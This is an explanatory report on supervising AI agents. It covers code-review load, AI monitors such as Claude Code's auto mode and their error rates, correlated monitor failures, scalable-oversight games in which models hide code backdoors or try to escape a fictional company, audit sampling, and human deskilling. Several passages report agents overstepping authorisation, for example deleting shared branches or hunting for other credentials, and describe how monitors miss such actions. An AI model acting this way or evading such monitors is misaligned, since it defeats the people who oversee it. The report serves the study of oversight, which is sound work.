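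Employees have responded by building tools to follow their agents' work and setting agents to sort other agents' requests. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, gives 22% as a share of employees' time. The share of sessions is probably right, because the estimate comes from summaries of chats, and a session about managing agents could take five minutes or an afternoon. The median employee's time in meetings also rose by 20% in a year, though part of that is due to the company's growth.

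All this comes from Anthropic, which makes the product it was studying, employs people who are unusually good at using it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the report took the perspective of a company that wants investment and lacked an assessment by independent auditors. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, found it strange to describe human attention as a "bottleneck". The word implies that the purpose of people is to keep the agents running, but an agent that waits for a person's decision may be working as it should.

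The commercial motive is a better reason to doubt the claims about productivity than the claims about waiting, which don't make the product look better. Anthropic has since interviewed people at 58 other companies for *Working with AI* (2026), and they often found AI most valuable where they had reorganised roles and workplaces around it. But all 58 companies used Claude, and the interviews can't confirm the measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish figures on how well people oversee its agents and let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would answer part of Posada's criticism.

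### More code for the same reviewers

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, outside researchers He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured what happened to code review as output grew among 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

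The developers roughly reached the target in the tenth month. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

Human reviewers did not keep up with the additional work. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median number of reviews with a comment stayed at about three a month per reviewer, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. If a comment is a reasonable sign of careful reading, reviewers were near their limit from the beginning and approved the additional work without reading it carefully. Comments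 are an imperfect sign, however, because a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, particularly if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious faults.

The code didn't get noticeably worse. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out a slower one, because these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The insurer would have a similar problem if it judged its supervisor by the number of payments it later had to recall, because customers rarely report being overpaid and may not know when they are underpaid.

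He and his colleagues advise companies to plan for review as carefully as for output. A company should set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go through without a person, and keep track of the code that people no longer look at. Otherwise reviewers make these decisions themselves when they are short of time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers experience the change, links the growing review load to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to agents state that humans must not review the code. Whether that is safe depends on how well AI systems can check one another.

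Human steps other than review can also hold up the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared the effects of successive AI tools on more than 100,000 developers who use the code-hosting site GitHub. Autocomplete raised commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Yet software releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

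Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 0.25, if AI and human effort start with equal weight in the standard constant-elasticity formula, doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and no amount of further AI effort can raise it more than 26% above its starting level. Real weights will differ, and the estimate describes tools that are already being replaced by better ones. A release also requires someone to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to adopt it, so the study doesn't show how much of the delay comes from checking agents' work.

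### Raising the ceiling

The insurer can let one person supervise more agents by lengthening the time the agents work unattended or by shortening the time that person spends on each request. An acceptance test, a check fixed in advance that the result must pass, can do both. Suppose the valuation agent has to confirm that its total matches the invoice and that every item is in the price table, and these checks settle half the questions it would have asked. It then works for 54 minutes between requests. The estimated number of agents one person can supervise rises from 10 to 19, and with nine agents the average time to clear a request falls from 30 minutes to under six.

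That is too optimistic, because the remaining questions will be the harder ones. If they take five minutes each, the average time with nine agents is about 21 minutes. The supervisor also misses whatever the test doesn't cover. For example, a total can match an invoice that a dishonest builder has inflated. Because she now sees only the cases that fail, she has less chance to learn what an ordinary claim looks like, which may weaken her judgement over time.

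Grouping similar requests saves her from having to recall the background each time. If she spends one of her three minutes per claim rereading the policy's wording on fitted carpets, six carpet claims together take 13 minutes instead of 18. But customers wait longer. When six such claims arrive every hour, the first has been waiting about 50 minutes by the time the sixth comes in. Seeing the claims side by side makes duplicates easier to spot, but it also encourages her to treat them alike. After four routine claims, she could easily miss that the fifth customer uses a wheelchair and can't wait for a new floor. If she misread the policy, the mistake would affect all six claims.

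Summaries save the most time. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word record of an agent's work takes 12 minutes to read and a 150-word summary takes 36 seconds. But the supervisor can't tell from a summary what it leaves out, and an agent that overlooked a damp report probably won't mention it. She can protect herself to some extent by also reading the full record for one case in twenty, chosen at random. This doubles her average reading time to 72 seconds per case, which is still a tenth of the time needed to read every record in full, but she would miss most of the faulty summaries.

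The order of the queue also matters, and agents are bad at setting it. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares them to children, one of whom wants a juice box opened as urgently as another wants help with a bleeding finger. Ordinary software could rank the insurer's requests by the sum at stake, whether the action is reversible and how long the customer has waited. Without the last criterion, the supervisor might never reach the small claims.

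Sometimes the best solution is to add a second supervisor. If two people share the queue from nine agents, the average time to clear a request falls from 30 minutes to under four, even if neither works faster. This costs another salary, which many companies bought agents to avoid. Each supervisor also sees only about half of an agent's requests, so if the valuation agent misreads four invoices in the same way, each may correct two without noticing the pattern.

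## Using AI systems to check other AI systems

A monitor is an AI system that checks the actions or output of other agents. It costs the insurer very little compared with the salary of a second supervisor. It typically reads each action an agent proposes, lets most of them go ahead, blocks some and sends the rest to a person. It responds within seconds and isn't affected by fatigue.

Suppose a monitor checks each payment for 2p and detects 60% of the wrong ones, the same share as the supervisor. It flags 1% of all payments, including false alarms, and each flag takes £2.50 of the supervisor's time, so the total cost is 4.5p per payment. If 1% of payments are wrong, the break-even loss falls from about £417 to £7.50. At 4.5p per payment, the insurer can have a monitor check practically every one.

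OpenAI uses a separate AI agent to review some of the actions of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where Codex may act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but the reviewing agent handled them instead and approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. According to OpenAI's documentation, the feature changes who reviews a request but doesn't expand what Codex is allowed to do.

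Meta uses a monitoring system called RADAR to decide which code changes people need to read. RADAR scores each change for risk, and a language model then reviews those that look safe enough. Any sign of danger rules out automatic approval. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. These caused incidents one-fiftieth as often as other changes, but RADAR handles mainly low-risk changes, so much of that difference would probably exist without it.

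### The automatic approver in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code approved more than 90% of its permission requests. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a monitor answers these requests instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design.

Claude Code can always read and search files without the monitor checking. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because people can review those edits later. The monitor checks all other actions, including running operating system commands, making web requests and starting sub-agents.

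The monitor is itself a Claude model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving something, and it leaves out the contents because they may include planted instructions. In the company's tests, adding both made the monitor worse at catching an agent that overstepped its instructions.

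The monitor has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. For example, a user once asked Claude to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project, and it started deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. It would also block an agent that responds to a login error by searching for other credentials, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

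When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system brings in a person. Sub-agents get an additional check when they receive their task. A sub-agent treats its parent's instructions as the user's, so a monitor that checked only the sub-agent's work could wrongly treat anything the parent asked for as authorised.

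The monitor works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and has instructions to err towards blocking. The second stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged and releases most of it. Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 real cases of overstepping | Misses on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
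| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

To see what these rates mean for a supervisor, suppose the insurer's agents take 10,000 actions a week, 20 of them harmful, and she spends three minutes on each alarm. The fast filter alone would send her about 867 alarms, 19 of them real, which would take 43 hours to review. Both stages together would send her about 57, 17 of them real, which would take less than three hours. The second stage saves her 40 hours a week but lets through two more harmful actions. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, she would still get 40 false alarms for at most one real one.

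The 17% figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in later tests, auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while paid testers who saw the same commands blocked 14%. Auto mode's rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, also attacked auto mode's monitor with invented cases. The monitor's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the projects it was protecting. According to the *Claude Code Complete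 User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When monitors make the same mistakes

The insurer could try to catch what one monitor misses by adding a second and holding any payment that either one flags. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of wrong payments. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But they may tend to miss the same payments. Let m be the share that each monitor misses and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Then

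share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. With m at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second monitor then catches fewer than half of the payments that the first one misses.

Correlation matters even more when the monitors are good. If each misses 1% of wrong payments, two independent monitors together miss one in 10,000. At a correlation of 0.5, they miss about one in 200, or 50 times as many.

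Recent measurements of ρ are not far below 0.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, mostly on whether one sentence followed from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and ranged from 0.33 to 0.46 across other tasks and instructions. With a correlation of 0.39, two monitors that each miss 10% would together miss 4.5%.

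Kohli also calculates how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. For k judges, the number is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which gives about 2.2 for the panel of nine and would approach only about 2.6 however many such judges were added. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those, so unanimous approval from an insurer's monitors would be weaker evidence than it seems.

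Buying monitors from different companies may help only a little. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and the most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a much larger set of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve. Models used as judges also tend to overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own provider.

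How a company combines several monitors also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the majority often outvoted it. An insurer that holds a payment when any monitor flags it will catch problems that only one monitor detects, but it will also get false alarms from every monitor it adds.

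All these studies used test questions, and monitors that watch agents may miss the same things more or less often than the studies suggest. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of five automatic approvers that judge a command by its text. The text doesn't always show what a command will do. For example, a command to remove temporary files may delete only those files in one project and all the source code in another, because its effect depends on a separate file. On one set of tasks, 19.7% ended in harm with no approver, compared with 14.8% to 18.8% with the five approvers. Auto mode had the lowest rate of the five, but Wu and colleagues ran both its agent and its monitor on other companies' models, so the figures don't describe the product as Anthropic sells it.

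The researchers' own system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, then shows the monitor what changed. When they used this method inside Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 14.8% of tasks to 10.0%. On a second set of tasks, where they had hidden the harm inside tools, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They designed the second set to expose this blind spot, so the improvement in ordinary work would be smaller. Even so, an insurer would probably gain more from giving its second monitor different evidence than from buying it from a different supplier. For instance, one monitor could read the payment request while the other recalculates the amount from the original invoice.

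A person is a more obvious source of independent judgement, but only if she pays attention. In Anthropic's test, the human testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

### Weaker systems checking stronger ones

An agent may eventually become so good at its work that neither its supervisor nor any monitor she trusts can easily judge the results. Layered oversight, one approach to what researchers call scalable oversight, uses weaker, trusted systems to help people check stronger, untrusted ones. In debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. In consultancy, the judge questions a single model. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next.

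How well this works depends on the gap in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured it by having language models play four games, in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is usually more capable. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H,

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

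The overseer has an even chance if the ratings are equal and a one in 11 chance (about 9%) if its rating is 400 points lower.

Each model had two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In their theory, skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. They used the fitted lines to predict how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability.

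| Game | The overseer's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify the one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to work best, but its 51.7% success rate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. More capable models were better judges in Debate but no better at winning as debaters, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the opponent's rating rose faster with ability than the overseer's.

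The predictions already assume the best number of nested steps. Adding steps narrows the ability gap at each one, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability. If equally able players have even chances, an overseer 400 points behind succeeds 9% of the time in one step. Two steps of 200 points each have a 24% chance, which gives about 6% overall, so nesting lowers the chance of success. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, the same overseer succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. Nesting therefore helps when checking is easier than deceiving, but too many steps reduce the benefit.

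The games differ from real oversight in several ways. The researchers instructed models to deceive, which may differ from deception that arises in training, and a simulated escape is much easier than a real one. The hidden faults were simpler than real ones, and the debaters always opposed each other, whereas real debaters might cooperate. Engels and colleagues measured single steps and calculated the results of several by assuming the steps were independent, an assumption that also fails for pairs of monitors. The overseers also had to rely mostly on their own judgement. An insurer whose monitor caught only 10% of a very capable agent's deceptions would have a serious problem, but ordinary software would still stop the agent from paying out more than £20,000 a day.

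Later work has not overturned the main finding that oversight succeeds less often as the gap grows. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still cites it, along with evidence that stronger debaters improve a judge's accuracy only modestly. Other researchers study methods for overseeing agents already in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes one with formal guarantees for agents that take a series of actions. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second model follows a person's conversation with an AI system and privately warns the person about possible manipulation, but can't block messages.

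*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has a person accept a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most 10% per check, a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three checks. But the limit has to hold for every check regardless of the earlier results. Three checks that all miss the same kind of error would not meet this condition.

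Companies have so far used simpler arrangements. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Auto mode resembles these protocols in a basic way, since its monitor originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus 4.6, which programmers could choose as their agent.

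### Sampling what the monitors pass

A monitor that raises no alarms may not be working. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, its automatic quality gate flagged none, while human reviewers found 23 defects. A language model that scored the conversations had often recorded such problems, and its notes described possible faults in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But its form had only three categories, so it listed mishandled order confirmations under "brand voice", and nobody had connected its scores to the gate. An insurer could test for a fault like this by planting a few wrong payments and checking whether anything stops them.

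Planted cases test how a monitor handles mistakes that somebody has thought of. To find out about other mistakes, a person has to check a random sample of what the monitors approved. Suppose the monitors approve 20,000 payments in a month, and a supervisor checks 300 of them and finds three wrong. Her best estimate is that 1% of the payments, or 200, are wrong, but the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 580. If she finds none, up to about 200 could still be wrong.

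The sample has to grow as failures become rarer. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the exact version of the 3 ÷ n rule of thumb. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than ε, an auditor must check ln 20 ÷ ln(1/(1 − ε)) cases and find no failures. The last column is calculated at five minutes per case.

| Failure rate to rule out | Faultless cases needed | Time to check them |
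|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,496 hours |

Checking the cases in the last row would take one person more than a year. A supervisor who noticed only 60% of wrong payments would need to check about two-thirds more cases.

Estimating a failure rate takes even more cases than ruling one out. An estimate within 50% of the true rate requires a sample of roughly 15 divided by that rate, or 15,000 payments if one in 1,000 is wrong. Much smaller samples are enough for common faults. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends about 200 records for estimating how often a violation occurs, or 292 if the grader notices only half of the violations. But a sample of 200 payments has an 82% chance of containing no example of a fault that affects one in 1,000.

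The insurer can reduce the work by sampling only where a miss is possible. Suppose exact checks by ordinary software can settle 80% of payments with certainty, so that all the misses are among the other 20%. To show that no more than one payment in 1,000 is wrong overall, the supervisor has to show that no more than one in 200 is wrong among that 20%. This takes a sample of 598 payments instead of 2,995.

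Another AI system can check the sample, but its false alarms can outnumber the real mistakes it finds. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that false alarms matter more than misses when violations are rare. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and an AI auditor has auto mode's original error rates, flagging 0.4% of correct payments and missing 17% of wrong ones. It would flag about five payments in 1,000, of which about four would be correct. A person would have to check its findings, and would still not learn of mistakes that both the auditor and the monitors miss.

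Sampling also keeps the supervisor familiar with ordinary claims. In OpenAI's illustration, only three actions in 10,000 reached a person. A supervisor who sees so few may not notice that builders' prices have risen and that the monitor's standard for a normal invoice is out of date. *Comprehension Audits* proposes checking how well people still understand what AI systems produce, and reports no known research on scaling human oversight itself to large volumes of AI output. Reading 300 ordinary claims a month would take the insurer's supervisor 25 hours, about twice as long as answering the alarms. A manager looking for savings may well cut this reading first, especially if the supervisor has found nothing wrong for several months.

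## How supervising AI weakens the supervisor

If the insurer's supervisor stops reading ordinary claims, she may gradually get worse at recognising a bad one. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. An operator who takes over needs more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong with the plant, but has had less practice than someone who runs it by hand every day. Bainbridge also worried that future operators who had only ever watched machines would lack the skills that operators in 1983 had gained from years of manual control.

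In the claims department, the valuation agent handles routine kitchen claims and refers harder cases to its supervisor, such as a house with three conflicting surveyors' reports. A supervisor who once valued a thousand kitchens herself can probably reconcile the reports, but a successor who has only approved the agent's valuations may not know where to begin.

Watching the automation work doesn't replace practice. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Operators are also in the rather odd position of checking how well a system does a job when the company installed it because it does that job better than they do.

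Three separate processes can weaken a supervisor of AI agents. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention when nearly every request is sound. Automation bias is accepting a machine's answer despite available evidence that it is wrong, which even a rested expert can do. Deskilling is losing the ability to judge the work. A break may cure approval fatigue, but it won't restore a skill the supervisor hasn't used for two years.

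### Approval rates and approval fatigue

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026, it reported 97%. When Claude presented a whole plan, however, users rejected it 39% of the time.

An approval rate of 97% sounds like proof that nobody is reading the requests, but it isn't. Let p again be the share of requests that are wrong and d the share of those that the reviewer notices, and let f be the share of sound requests that she refuses. Then

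approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f.

If 3% of requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, but so does one who misses every wrong request and refuses about 3% of the sound ones at random. When mistakes are rare, the approval rate therefore gives almost no information about how well a reviewer detects them. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because Claude may have started making better requests. Anthropic thinks most requests are for safe, routine commands, but also suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

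The 39% figure shows that users don't approve everything they see. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another method or have changed their minds, and a request to run one command gives them less to disagree with. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't prove that users would miss a dangerous command.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who blocked only 14% of dangerous commands, is better evidence because it measured d directly. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the insurer's supervisor noticed only 5% of wrong payments, a £2.50 review would be worthwhile only for losses above £5,000.

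The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, although testers who completed 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the beginning. They also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The 17% is more surprising, because it means that testers approved about five in six dangerous commands before a long session could have tired them. Some may already have been in the habit of approving requests, some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that Claude's commands were safe.

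Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. A company may therefore have fewer approval points in practice than on paper.

### Trusting the answer over the evidence

Suppose a supervisor sees an invoice for £93 beside the agent's valuation of £390, which comes with a well-written explanation. If she reads both and approves £390, her problem is automation bias rather than fatigue.

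Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, bring together research on how supervising AI weakens the supervisor. People have taken ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. They are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents have assumed that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, which makes them hard to give up.

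Finding the evidence against an answer may also take expertise. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing how well agents do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. It didn't, but the file it produced was tidy and the figures were inside the accepted range, so the file would have passed an automatic check.

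The scientists checked how the agent had arrived at the figures and found that it had used a single fly to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a different fly, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer. Similarly, the valuation agent could price the damage in one room, assume the rest of the house is the same and come close to the right total by luck.

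Another task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so Ryo plotted their positions as two curves. If the curves rose and fell together, he would know at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot can still look plausible when the labels don't match the movement. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the code will still run without errors.

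The fieldwork covered one laboratory, where the scientists were looking for faults because they were testing the agents, so it can't show how often ordinary users miss such mistakes. But Ryo's supervision depended heavily on knowing how flies walk, and reading the agent's records would have been a poor substitute for that knowledge. In another example that Passi and Singh give, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

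Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Developers tend to provide buttons for intervening but neglect to help people understand the system or see what it is doing, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

### Losing a skill or never learning it

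Medicine provides the best-known evidence of deskilling. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI for spotting these growths, but used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

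The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that other differences between the two groups of patients probably remain. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so any growths the doctors missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and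 clinical reasoning from October 2026, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

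| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Their later figure comes from just 476 colonoscopies, and they would probably have improved over two years anyway. For the experienced doctors, the results are still compatible with a lasting fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

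The two studies also measured different things. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, and cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps for them. A temporary effect seems plausible, since three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. The Polish doctors may have been able to recognise adenomas as well as ever but searched for them less actively. If so, "deskilling" is a misleading name for this, and they could recover fairly quickly.

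A beginner who relies on AI may have no skill to recover. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published by Anthropic in January 2026, of how programmers learn with and without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers learned Trio, a programming library new to them all. They completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz, but only one group had AI assistance for the tasks.

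Engineers with AI scored 50% on the quiz and those without it scored 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the score of the group without AI, though news reports called it "17% lower". *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the effect as 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for a single learning session. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin found that AI use impaired the engineers' ability to understand concepts, read code and find bugs, all of which they would need to supervise a coding agent.

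The engineers' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the AI. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, about as well as the group without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The researchers randomly assigned who got AI but not how they used it, so keener learners may have asked more questions. The quiz also tested people on something they had only just learned, so the study can't show whether the gap would last.

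Learning with AI doesn't always leave people worse off. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records. An AI that marks polyps on a screen may teach trainees what to look for, whereas one that writes a programmer's code for her takes away her practice.

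### The argument that agent design is to blame

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current ways of building and deploying agents make human oversight worse, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers measure an agent's speed and accuracy but treat its supervisor as a separate matter. The supervisor is often a user who wants to finish a task and is also supposed to judge the safety of every step, using information that arrives faster than anyone can read it. The more the agent does, the less the user practises the judgement needed to check it.

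A feedback loop may also weaken supervision. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. Tired supervisors approve work that sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training may reward agents for producing more of it, which makes later supervisors even less careful. Agents might even learn which faults people tend to miss. Each step is credible, but nobody has yet shown the whole loop in a deployed agent.

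One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people supervising an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a plan that may be changing. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, and recommend several design changes. But they argue that a better interface alone can't fully make up for the fatigue of long sessions or a supervisor's lack of expertise, so employers also have to change how they organise work.

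In Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy, experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it nearly twice as often per turn as new ones, which seems to be evidence against the idea that using agents simply makes people passive. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people remain engaged when a decision interests them. However, neither figure measures how many mistakes people missed. A user can become quicker to stop an agent that is visibly stuck while becoming less likely to notice that it has used one fly to represent all the others.

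Mitchell and colleagues are persuasive about short-term attention, where Anthropic's experiment supports them, and about interfaces that make checking unnecessarily hard. Their broader claim that supervising agents erodes people's skills over years is much less certain. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, chatbots and medical imaging, and no study they describe follows the same supervisors of agents for years. Any loss of skill may also come from a lack of practice rather than from oversight itself. A supervisor who recalculates some of an agent's valuations herself is still overseeing it, and the practice probably keeps her skills fresh.

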